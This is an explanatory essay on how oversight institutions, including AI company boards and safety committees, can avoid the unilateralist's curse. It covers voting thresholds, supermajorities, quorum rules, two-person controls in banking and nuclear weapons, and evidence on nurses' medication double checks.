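Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone who wants the common good and can act or block alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to apply this principle.

Under the collective deliberation model, people share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is the obvious first step, but it takes time, and they may not know who else could act. If the question is whether to publish dangerous information, telling more people may itself do the damage. Well-informed colleagues can also still disagree after a full discussion.

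Under the meta-rationality model, each person corrects their own estimate, as a careful bidder does. A committee member's decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so the member should consider what the others' restraint implies about the action's value. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before someone acts, assuming that the true values of possible actions vary around zero as widely as the errors in people's estimates. Each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four.

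For four people facing an action worth −1, that higher bar cuts the risk of wrongful action from 49.9% to 8.8%. But if the action is worth +1, the chance that all four wrongly fail to take it rises from less than 0.1% to 6.3%.

The argument for holding back fails if everyone follows it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers a case in which each person receives only a good or a bad impression of an action. Suppose five people's impressions are each right 75% of the time, and good and bad actions are equally common. You have a good impression. If everyone acts on their own impression and nobody else has acted, the other four must all have had bad ones, so the chance that the action is good is only 3.6%. You should therefore hold back. But if everyone reasons this way, you learn nothing from the others' inaction and should trust your own impression after all.

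People can escape this circle by acting on a good impression only some of the time. With 15 people, the right proportion is about 15%. The group then takes 43% of harmful actions, compared with 99% if everyone follows their impression, but it also misses 18% of good ones, so its overall error rate is about 30%. Private caution therefore prevents the worst of the curse, but it is a poor substitute for a decision procedure. One person deciding alone would be wrong only 25% of the time, and a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

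Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that if identical people cannot communicate, none of them can improve the outcome by departing alone from the best strategy they can all share. He added that the group might well do better by giving its members different roles.

Under the moral deference model, people keep their own opinions but let the group, or one person in it, decide whether to act. Bostrom and colleagues offer the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule reduces the risk of wrongful action. If only the tallest of the five committee members may order a shutdown, the risk falls from 57.8% to 15.9%. In more practical versions, people follow existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote. Someone who cannot consult the others can imagine how they would vote.

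Scientists have sometimes deferred in this way. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work.

Someone still has to decide who gets a vote. If only those able to act may vote, the result can favour action, because this excludes some people who thought the action unwise and so never prepared for it. It also excludes the public, who may bear most of the harm. But outsiders may not know enough to judge, and sometimes nobody can inform them without revealing the secret in question.

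For an oversight institution, moral deference is the most practical of the three because it doesn't rely on each insider to correctly interpret the others' silence. Bylaws can require a vote, and access controls can stop an engineer from acting alone.

### How people behave in experiments

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on the unilateralist's curse with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. People often imposed an outcome on everyone when their own information only slightly favoured it, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and this sometimes held them back. Overall, they acted alone too often, though less so when only a few people could act and participants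 knew the stakes were high.

Baldava's *Unilateralist* is a computer model of one of these games. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player gets a private clue that is between 51% and 100% reliable. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B.

In Baldava's approximation of the experimental data, players in groups of three insisted on B once a clue was about 76% reliable, very close to the ideal of 75%. Players in groups of 40 barely adjusted for the larger group, requiring about 77% when they should have required about 96%. Raising the reward from one cent to a dollar increased the reliability players required by about four percentage points, which made groups of three slightly too cautious.

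Games played for a dollar are weak evidence of how people decide whether to dismiss a chief executive. Still, they suggest that the unilateralist's curse is a smaller problem on a board of five, whose members know they will be held responsible, than in a live system that hundreds of engineers can change.

### Has acting alone mostly been good?

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but doubts that it matters everywhere. Many institutions already catch over-optimistic decisions. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to find such dangers. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and society benefits from the few that succeed.

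Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he placed future AI in all three categories. Governments have passed AI laws since then, but his argument still gives designers a useful test, which is whether anyone else can block an action. An engineer who proposes a release that three other teams must approve has little reason to hold back, but one who can publish a model's weights alone has no later check to rely on.

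A more hostile essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that lone dissenters have done far more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack. It mainly argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the risk of losing promotions or going to prison. In its view, a general principle of conformity would add to that pressure, even though people already understand the dangers in fields that need special caution, such as weapons research.

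Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They write that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle throughout history would have done more good than harm. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), called it embarrassing that the principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. A list of successful dissenters cannot settle the question, because it leaves out everyone who acted alone and was wrong.

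The 2013 version of the paper by Bostrom and colleagues also gives two possible explanations for why acting alone may have been beneficial. The first is luck. Many separate inventions may amount to a single bet on science that happened to pay off, in which case the principle is still sound. The second is that the curse offset excessive deference to authority. If that deference persists, removing only the curse could make things worse. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that instinctive conformity may already correct for the curse. But participants in experiments by Lewis and colleagues still acted too often, which counts against this as a general rule.

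Some readers of the "mostly good" essay also argued that past successes are a poor guide because modern technology lets one person cause worldwide, irreversible harm. Another proposed that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", since a group learns little from its members' agreement if they have all suppressed their doubts. The second reply is more useful for a committee, because its members can argue freely and still be bound by a vote.

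### What the model leaves out

The model applies only to people with good motives. A saboteur doesn't care whether an action serves the common good, and appeals to conformity won't stop one. But the number of people with access still matters. If one employee in a thousand were hostile, and 200 employees could each change a system alone, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of them was a saboteur.

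Bad motives can also make a group's restraint misleading. Most colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against Daniel Ellsberg's decision to leak them. But as one reader of the "mostly good" essay pointed out, many of them had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that the leak would harm the public. Bostrom and colleagues add that conformity can strengthen groups that ought to be weaker, such as a criminal cartel whose members would otherwise desert it. The same could be true of a company's leadership if its members all profit from hiding a risk.

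The model also leaves out the personal consequences of acting. An engineer who shuts down a profitable service may lose a job, so each may wait for someone else to do it. Campos-Mercade (2020) used a laboratory experiment and field data on bystanders to study actions that are morally right but require a personal sacrifice. Where most people were willing to do the right thing, one person alone was more likely to act than a group. Giving more people an emergency switch can therefore produce too many shutdowns when pressing it has no personal consequences, and too few when everyone fears them.

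Real colleagues share information, training and incentives, so their errors are correlated. In the five-member example, a correlation of 0.5 between any two members' errors lowers the risk of wrongful action from 57.8% to about 41%. If all five make exactly the same error, the risk falls to 15.9%, the same as for one person acting alone. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make agreement weaker evidence that the members are right, as with the OpenAI directors who had all seen Sutskever's memo.

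## How many people should have to agree?

The simplest way to avoid the unilateralist's curse is to require several people to approve an action before anyone takes it. Under a k-of-n threshold, at least k of an institution's n members must approve. A few members can force through something harmful if k is too low, or block something necessary if it is too high.

### Withstanding hostile members

Suppose up to f of the n members are hostile and will vote together in whatever way does the most harm. To prevent them from forcing an action through on their own, k must be greater than f.

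They can also refuse to approve something the institution urgently needs to do. The other n − f members can then act without them only if k is n − f or less. A threshold that guards against both dangers must therefore satisfy

f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f

and such a number exists only if n is at least 2f + 1. Withstanding one hostile member takes three members and a threshold of two. A committee of two cannot manage it. If one approval is enough, the hostile member can act alone, and if both must approve, the hostile member can block everything. Withstanding two hostile members takes five members and a threshold of three.

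This guarantee holds only if everyone else judges correctly. On a committee of three with a threshold of two, a hostile member who wants a harmful action needs only one of the other two to err. If each of them errs 15.9% of the time, as in the earlier example of the five-member safety committee, the hostile member succeeds 29.2% of the time. On a committee of five with a threshold of three, the hostile member needs two of the other four to err, and the chance falls to 12.1%. Extra members are therefore useful even to an institution that expects only one rogue member.

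Extra members also make a committee harder to corrupt. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) argues that a committee may benefit from members who contribute no new information, because outsiders then have to win over more people. In the paper's model, the best committee is larger when outsiders have more at stake in the decision.

Cryptographers use the same arithmetic to protect keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to divide a secret number into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it. The method works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. The secret is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is another point on the curve. With five pieces and a threshold of three, the owners can still recover the secret after losing two pieces,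 and a thief who steals two of the remaining three learns nothing.

Shamir pointed out that a company could give its president three pieces of the key that signs its cheques, each vice-president two and every other executive one. With a threshold of three pieces, the president could sign cheques alone. A threshold restrains individuals only if no individual controls enough votes or pieces to meet it.

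### Members who count as one bloc

One person can control several votes without formally holding them. Someone who appoints, employs or can dismiss several members can pressure them all at once, and anyone who bribes or deceives that person may gain all their votes. A cautious designer therefore treats members with the same appointer or employer as one bloc and sets f to at least the size of that bloc.

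A seven-member board that acts by a majority of four can withstand any three hostile directors if its members are independent of one another. If a founder appoints three of the seven, the board can withstand the founder's bloc but not the bloc and one more hostile director. If the founder appoints four, no threshold is safe, because the bloc can force an action if the threshold is four or lower and block one if it is four or higher. The company would then have to expand the board to nine, with independent directors in both new seats, or give someone else the right to fill some of the founder's four seats.

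Counting people this way is a precaution, and it can be wrong about individuals. Sutskever worked for Altman at OpenAI and still voted to dismiss him. It can also be wrong in the opposite direction, since directors appointed by different people may be old friends or own shares in the same company.

### When honest members make mistakes

Most members of an oversight institution will never be hostile, so the choice of threshold also has to account for honest mistakes. The table again uses the five-member committee, with a harmful action worth −1 and a good one worth +1. It compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.5 between any two members.

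| Approvals required | Harmful action passes, independent errors | Harmful action passes, correlated errors | Good action passes, independent errors | Good action passes, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 57.8% | 41.4% | 99.99% | 98.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 18.1% | 21.1% | 99.7% | 95.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 3.1% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 4.7% | 81.9% | 78.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 42.2% | 58.6% |

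If errors are independent, requiring a second approval removes most of the unilateralist's curse while blocking very few good actions. A simple majority lets through 3.1% of harmful actions and 96.9% of good ones. Above a majority, the share of good actions blocked rises steeply. Unanimity stops nearly every harmful action but also more than half of the good ones.

Correlated errors make every threshold above one less protective. Compared with a simple majority whose members err independently, a simple majority with correlated errors approves more than three times as many harmful actions, and even a threshold of four approves more. An institution may therefore gain more from members who have separate sources of information than from requiring another vote.

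Unanimity can even be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. The paper attributes the rule to the risk that outsiders had captured the court. When every judge votes the same way, it is hard to tell an honest court from a bribed one, whereas a dissenting vote suggests that nobody controls the whole bench.

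The same thing can happen on the five-member committee. Suppose that good and harmful actions are equally common, and that in 5% of cases a bribe or a forged report makes all five members approve regardless of the action's value. In the other 95%, they err independently. An action that all five approve is then good 90% of the time, while one that passes four to one is good 99.3% of the time. A quick unanimous vote for something drastic is therefore a good reason to ask where the members got their information, though few institutions would want to overturn unanimous decisions on this ground.

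### How the costs of error set the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the general rule. Raising the threshold from three to four changes the outcome only when exactly three members approve, so four is better if an action with exactly three approvals isn't worth taking.

On the five-member committee with independent errors, a good action is 5.3 times as likely as a harmful one to get exactly three approvals. If good and harmful actions are equally common, requiring four approvals is better than requiring three only if wrongful action does more than 5.3 times as much harm as wrongful blocking. Requiring five is better than requiring four only if wrongful action does more than 149 times as much harm. If it does more than about 4,200 times as much, the committee should not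 act even if all five members approve.

These break-even points fall sharply if the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5. A threshold of four then becomes the best choice at a ratio of about 1.8, and unanimity at about 6. Above about 39, the committee should never act on its votes alone. Each approval is weaker evidence when errors are correlated, so an institution with like-minded members needs to require more approvals. The break-even points also halve if harmful proposals are twice as common as good ones.

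Few people could say whether publishing a model's weights by mistake would be 50 or 100 times as bad as wrongly keeping them private. The calculation is still useful because the same threshold is best across a wide range of ratios. If errors are independent, four of five is the best threshold for both ratios. If errors are substantially correlated, even five votes don't justify publication at either ratio, and the members need better evidence before they decide. Mistakenly ordering a halt does much less harm if the company can lift it the next morning, so that kind of halt can have a lower threshold.

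Sah and Stiglitz also show that a simple majority is best if members are as likely to make one kind of error as the other and accepting every proposal would, on average, produce neither a gain nor a loss. A larger committee should have a higher threshold, but the threshold should rise by less than the number of members added. In their model, members vote yes or no without sharing their reasons, so a committee that discusses its evidence properly can do better.

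Members may also differ in skill. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule for a more general set of yes-or-no choices. Giving more weight to the votes of members who judge better improves accuracy. If members judge independently, the ideal weight for each vote is the logarithm of the odds that the member is right. A member who is right 90% of the time should then outvote two members who are each right 70% of the time, but not three.

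Giving an expert extra votes has the same drawback as giving the president three pieces of the key in Shamir's scheme. It makes an oversight institution's decisions more accurate if the expert is honest, but it also makes the institution more vulnerable to a dishonest expert. The institution can get much of the benefit more safely by having the expert brief the other members before an equal vote.

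### Time and bargaining

Getting people to agree also takes time. Suppose each member of the five-person committee has an 80% chance of answering the phone within an hour, independently of the others. The committee can reach at least two members 99% of the time, at least three 94%, at least four 74%, and all five only 33%. A rule that works well for a planned release can therefore fail in an emergency, even if every member would have approved.

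*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) builds a theory of voting rules around this trade-off. Requiring more people to agree lowers each person's risk of having a harmful decision imposed on them, but makes agreement harder to reach. The best threshold minimizes the combined burden of expected harm and bargaining effort, and it differs between decisions. People will accept slow bargaining over changes to their property rights, because a bad decision could ruin them, but not over routine public services.

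The group members in Buchanan and Tullock's model pursue their own interests, unlike the well-meaning people in the model of the unilateralist's curse. Their self-interest is another reason not to let any member act alone. If every resident of a town could order road repairs at public expense, each would order too many, because the neighbours would pay most of the bill. Buchanan and Tullock note that giving the decision to a single commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less than this.

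Self-interest also makes unanimity especially hard to reach. When everyone must agree, each member can demand a favour in return for their vote. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock describe towns where the owners of 20% of nearby property can block an exception to the planning rules. An applicant who needs consent from the other 80% can ignore a few owners who make unreasonable demands, but one who needs everybody's consent has to satisfy them all. A director whose vote is required for a safety halt could similarly hold out for a promotion or a change in the budget. Requiring one vote fewer than unanimity removes most of that power.

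### Why unanimity can backfire

The figures for the five-member committee assume that members vote according to their own judgement, but a unanimity rule may give them a reason not to. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that a jury that must be unanimous to convict can both convict innocent defendants and acquit guilty ones more often than a jury that decides by majority.

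Suppose three jurors start out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, and each receives a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Conviction requires all three votes. One juror's clue points to innocence. If the other two vote according to their clues, this juror's vote matters only when both of them vote to convict. Two clues then point to guilt and one to innocence, so there is a 70% chance that the defendant is guilty. The juror should therefore vote to convict, despite their own clue.

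If all three jurors reason like this, everyone votes to convict and the votes carry no information. In the stable outcome, jurors who see a clue pointing to innocence still vote to convict 31% of the time on a jury of three and 65% of the time on a jury of six. A jury of six that must be unanimous to convict then convicts 18.6% of innocent defendants and acquits 48.5% of guilty ones. If four votes out of six are enough to convict, those figures fall to 7.0% and 25.6%.

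Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this theory in the laboratory. Groups of three or six people had to decide which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. One jar held seven red balls and three blue ones, and the other held the reverse. Each person privately saw one ball from the chosen jar and then voted. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed a unanimous vote to choose the jar that stood for guilt. In some rounds the groups held a straw poll first.

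Without a straw poll, players under unanimity often voted against what they had seen. Those whose ball pointed to innocence voted for guilt 36% of the time in groups of three, close to the predicted 31%, and 48% of the time in groups of six, well below the predicted 65%. Contrary to the theory, groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. Players voted strategically less often than the theory required, and under unanimity one vote for innocence is enough to prevent a conviction.

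The same reasoning applies when members' evidence varies in strength. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, analysed jurors whose evidence varies continuously, as the five committee members' estimates do, and identified when unanimity favours convicting the innocent. Suppose the five members weigh both errors equally, their errors are independent, and good and harmful actions are equally common. If they all vote strategically under unanimity, each approves any action with an estimate above about −1.14, instead of above zero. The committee then passes 5.3% of harmful actions, compared with 0.01% if members vote on their own judgement. A simple majority passes 3.1%, so unanimity gives less protection in this case. The effect shrinks if members consider wrongful action much worse than wrongful blocking, because they then need stronger evidence to approve.

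Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds two features of real trials to the model, the possibility of a mistrial and limited communication before the vote. If a split jury leads to a new trial, a single vote to convict can prevent an acquittal, so a juror's vote may matter even when everyone else thinks the defendant is innocent. Coughlan finds that either feature can make honest voting the sensible choice, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Most of the laboratory players revealed their clues honestly in the straw poll, which supports the argument about communication.

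An oversight institution can copy both features. Its members can write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's, then discuss them. It can also treat a failed vote as a reason to gather more evidence and vote again, so that no member feels a single objection is final. Coughlan's result still depends on members wanting the same thing. A member who secretly wants the action blocked has no reason to be honest in a straw poll, and a unanimity rule gives that member a veto.

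### The dispute over supermajorities

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, such as two-thirds or three-quarters, so it lets a minority block a decision. If six of a board's eight directors must agree to dismiss a chief executive, three directors can keep that person in office.

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg opposes supermajority rules for this reason, among others. *What if the framers got something critical wrong?* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2023) reports her argument that they preserve arrangements the group no longer supports. The rules do not distinguish between kinds of minority, so they are just as likely to strengthen a privileged minority as a vulnerable one, even though people often defend them as protection for the vulnerable. On a company's board, the minority that benefits may be a founder and two loyal colleagues. In *Tyranny of the Minority*,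 Cantalupo makes a similar complaint about votes inside American law schools.

Under simple majority rule, a losing minority can also win the next vote by persuading a few people to change sides. If directors who favour a safety measure lose by four votes to five, they need to persuade only one colleague, whereas under a two-thirds rule they would need to persuade two.

Schwartzberg instead proposes long and serious deliberation followed by a simple majority vote, so that people who lose feel able to accept the result. The law professor Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, replies that she concedes much of the case for supermajorities. She accepts that some bias towards the status quo is justified, because people need to plan their lives. She also favours requiring a legislature to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an interval between the votes, which Posner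 sees as another way of building in the same bias.

In practice, though, a minority can block a supermajority vote for as long as it holds together, but it can only delay a majority that stays convinced through two votes. For an AI company's board, two votes a week apart would be a reasonable check on a decision that can wait, such as a permanent change to the company's safety rules. They would work less well for dismissing the chief executive, who could spend the week putting pressure on wavering directors, as OpenAI's board feared Altman would. A second vote also catches mistakes only if the directors learn something between the two votes.

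The case for requiring a supermajority is strongest for actions that nobody can reverse. A board that wrongly delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't recall weights it has already published. Inaction can also be risky, though. If a dangerous model is already running, requiring a supermajority to shut it down lets a minority of the board keep it running.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski points out that a voting rule doesn't logically have to give special protection to the status quo. It could instead name a preferred option, which would win whenever a large enough minority supported it, whether or not it was already in force. He knew of no real examples. A five-member safety committee could adopt such a rule by requiring a model to be off whenever at least two members wanted it off, both before and after launch. One hostile member could not shut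 the model down if the other four wanted it running. But there would be more needless shutdowns, since two mistaken members could cause one.

### Quorums, abstentions, empty seats and ties

Two boards that both decide by majority can need very different numbers of votes, depending on whom they count. An absolute rule requires a fraction of all members, including those who are absent or abstain. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) observes that theorists usually compare simple majorities with larger or smaller fractions, and draws attention to the separate choice of whom to count.

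Suppose a board has nine seats, of which two are vacant. Five of the seven directors attend a meeting, and two of the five abstain.

| A majority of | Number counted | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 3 | 2 |
| Directors present | 5 | 3 |
| Directors in office | 7 | 4 |
| All seats | 9 | 5 |

If the board counts only votes cast and four of the five directors present abstain, the fifth decides alone. Counting everyone present, as Delaware law does by default, prevents this because an abstention then has the same effect as a vote against. Counting all seats protects even better against a small faction, but in this example it gives each of the five a veto.

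A quorum rule can also give one person a veto. If five directors must attend and exactly five do, any one of them can end the meeting by walking out. A lower quorum removes that power but lets fewer people decide. A company can reduce the problem by letting directors attend by video, and by allowing a second meeting with a lower quorum if directors deliberately stay away from the first.

Vacancies can make a voting threshold fail. A committee of three that acts by a majority of its current members can withstand one rogue member. If one member leaves, the remaining two must agree, so either can block a decision. If a second leaves, the last member can act alone. Requiring two approvals regardless of vacancies prevents that, but then the last member cannot act even in an emergency. The committee's rules can avoid both outcomes by naming substitutes in advance. Someone other than the chief executive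 should choose them, or the chief executive could weaken the committee by leaving seats empty.

In the standard model, simple majority does better than unanimity when the number of members is fixed. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2017), in *A note on the possible advantage of size flexibility in committees*, find that unanimity can do better on average when the number varies. Because this result depends on particular assumptions, it is a weak reason to give every member of a shrinking board a veto.

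Ties can arise when an even number of people vote. *An application of simple majority rule to a group* (2023) shows that simple majority rule can work for such groups, but they need a rule for breaking ties. Many bodies give the chair a second, casting vote. With this rule, a committee of four with the same independent errors as before passes a harmful action 6.8% of the time, exactly as often as a committee of three, so the fourth member does not make the committee more accurate.

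A casting vote also makes a hostile chair much more dangerous. The chair of a four-member committee needs only one of the other three to approve a harmful action by mistake, which happens 40.4% of the time. If tied motions fail instead, the chair needs two of the three, and the chance drops to 6.8%.

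## Do two-person rules work?

Two-person rules are meant to stop insiders whom voting thresholds don't constrain, such as an engineer who already has the password. Banks, armed forces and hospitals have relied on such rules, with mixed results. A second person makes lone theft or sabotage much harder, but catches honest mistakes less often than people expect and offers little protection if the two collude.

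### What the rule needs

In 2008 Terry Childs, a network administrator, locked San Francisco's city government out of its computer networks for weeks. Childs was the only person with the access keys and at first refused to hand them over, even after he was jailed. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen 2017), a history written for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, cites the case as an example of what one administrator with sole control can do.

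A two-person rule needs more than a second signature to stop one insider. Both people must understand the task. The US Air Force requires each member of a two-person team to be able to detect an incorrect or unlawful act quickly, so someone who only watches doesn't count. Each person also needs something the other lacks, such as a key or half of a code, and a lock has to enforce the split. On the Titan II missile, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both keys (Wellerstein 2018, *Two-man rule*). Finally, the second person must be free to refuse.

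Two British robberies show why that freedom matters. In 1983 robbers at a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow threatened the two guards who each knew part of the vault's combination, and escaped with about £26 million in gold and other valuables. An employee had told them which guards to threaten. In 2004 a gang took £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast after seizing relatives of two officials who had keys to the vault. The two-person rule worked in a narrow sense, since nobody opened either vault alone, but a rule that protects against one bad insider doesn't stop an outsider who can threaten both keyholders. An AI company that expects a foreign intelligence service to go after its models has the same problem, so it has good reason to keep the keyholders' names confidential.

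### From bank vaults to missile silos

Pedersen traces two-person rules back to at least a century before the Cold War missile crews that many people associate with them. In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, and kept the keys off the train. But the company didn't look after the keys well enough, and thieves with accomplices inside the company copied both and stole the gold.

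American banks adopted the rule largely to protect themselves from lawsuits. If a customer claimed that jewels had vanished from a safe-deposit box, the bank wanted to show that its staff could not have opened the box. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants were often "handling both keys" while the customer was out of sight. It advised companies never to keep a key to a box they had rented out. By 1914 one company could tell the courts that opening a box required "the joint act of the customer and the Company". The rule can also protect honest staff at an AI company, because an engineer who cannot copy a model alone is a less likely suspect if it leaks.

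The United States added coded locks to the nuclear weapons it kept with its NATO allies. In the early 1960s there were thousands of these weapons, under very light guard. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described an armed aircraft on a German runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry beside it. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered technical controls on the weapons. Wiesner wanted the locks to stop a lone "psychotic", unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and anyone who seized a weapon by force. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, presents the controls as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but Kennedy gave the order four months earlier.

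A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In early versions, two technicians each set half of a new code, so neither knew all of it. Today, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook, at least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. Crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers also need a code from outside before they can use their weapons. Two rogue officers in a silo therefore can't launch a missile merely by agreeing to turn their keys.

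Each extra control helps prevent unauthorized use, the "never" half of the always/never dilemma, but may block authorized use, the "always" half. In *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, Elliott (2005) repeats a famous story that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch. Elliott cites only one source for the story, and the Air Force has denied it. The conflict is real, though. Anderson explains that Britain worried its submarines might be unable to fire if an attack destroyed the government that held the codes, so it keeps the arming material in safes on board, along with a letter from the prime minister, and relies on the officers to agree.

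The best-known refusal happened aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface. According to Anderson, its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, which required the agreement of the three senior officers on board. One of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. If the captain could have decided alone, he might have started a nuclear war. But requiring agreement would not have helped if Arkhipov had shared the captain's mistake or felt unable to contradict him.

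### The order itself

American two-person rules do not restrain the president. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, quotes Air Force doctrine that the president "retains sole authority for the execution and termination of nuclear operations". The officers at the end of the chain check whether an order is genuine but do not judge whether it is wise. A determined president could also go around the defense secretary, as former secretary William Perry confirmed, although some people used to think the secretary could block an order. A congressional hearing in November 2017 considered whether the military would refuse an unsound order. Wellerstein did not find the answers reassuring, because the military seemed to have no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted.

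There are serious arguments for sole authority. A president may have only minutes to respond to an attack. If two people had to agree, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of them. Supporters also want an elected civilian, not a general, to make the decision, and early in the Cold War presidents several times restrained more belligerent military advisers.

Wellerstein takes the arguments about speed and deterrence seriously but points out that civilian control does not require one civilian to decide alone. Two could share the decision, and it could revert to one under conditions set in advance. Relying on officers to disobey is harder to reconcile with civilian control, because it gives the military an informal veto.

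An AI company could easily leave the same gap. Suppose two engineers must approve any export of a model's weights, but both will approve whenever the chief executive tells them to. The rule stops either engineer from exporting the weights alone, but it doesn't stop the chief executive. Closing the gap requires giving one of the approvals to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as a member of a safety committee.

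### Evidence from hospital medication

Hospitals provide much better evidence than missile silos on whether a second person catches honest mistakes. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before one of them gives the dose, especially to a child.

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which researchers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses, meaning that each nurse works through the steps without hearing the other's answer. Nurses almost always performed some kind of check, but only 1% of the required checks were independent. In 93%, the nurses shared information as they went, so the second nurse may have seen what the first one led them to expect. The researchers found about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check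 and 71 without, counting any departure from the prescription or the rules for giving the medicine as an error.

The study was observational. Nurses skipped or cut short only 231 of the required checks, and those doses may have differed from the rest. When double-checking was optional, the doses that nurses double-checked had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others. The nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

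Earlier research did not settle the question either. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of which were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. In the simulation reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), only seven of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked caught a planted error, compared with two of 22 pairs assigned to single checks.

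*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, March 2026) reports the strongest test so far, which used 41 two-hour simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair of nurses gave some medicines after a single check and others after an independent double check, in random order, and the researchers had planted errors in both sets.

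The table compares their results with a rough calculation of what two nurses would catch if each missed errors independently of the other. One nurse working alone missed 33.7% of errors, so two such nurses would both miss 11.4%, and at least one would catch the other 88.6%.

| Nurses | Caught by one nurse | Expected from two if errors were independent | Caught by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
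| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |

Overall, the second nurse provided about half the benefit expected if the two checks were independent. Experienced nurses came close to the full benefit. Early-career nurses gained nothing, although their decline from 73% to 67% could easily be due to chance. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share the task. Double-checking also added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

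Westbrook wants hospitals to let nurses decide when a second check is worthwhile. An American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks saw no rise in errors, deaths or length of stay among 4,417 patients over 40 months, though other changes in that time could have hidden a small harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip checks because they are interrupted, overworked or short of colleagues, or because they believe the risk is low. The review recommends concentrating independent checks on higher-risk situations and giving nurses the time and staff to do them properly.

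If an AI company required a second approval for every small configuration change, reviewers would probably sign in a hurry. They would likely check more carefully if the company reserved the rule for a few dangerous steps, such as exporting weights or switching off a safety system.

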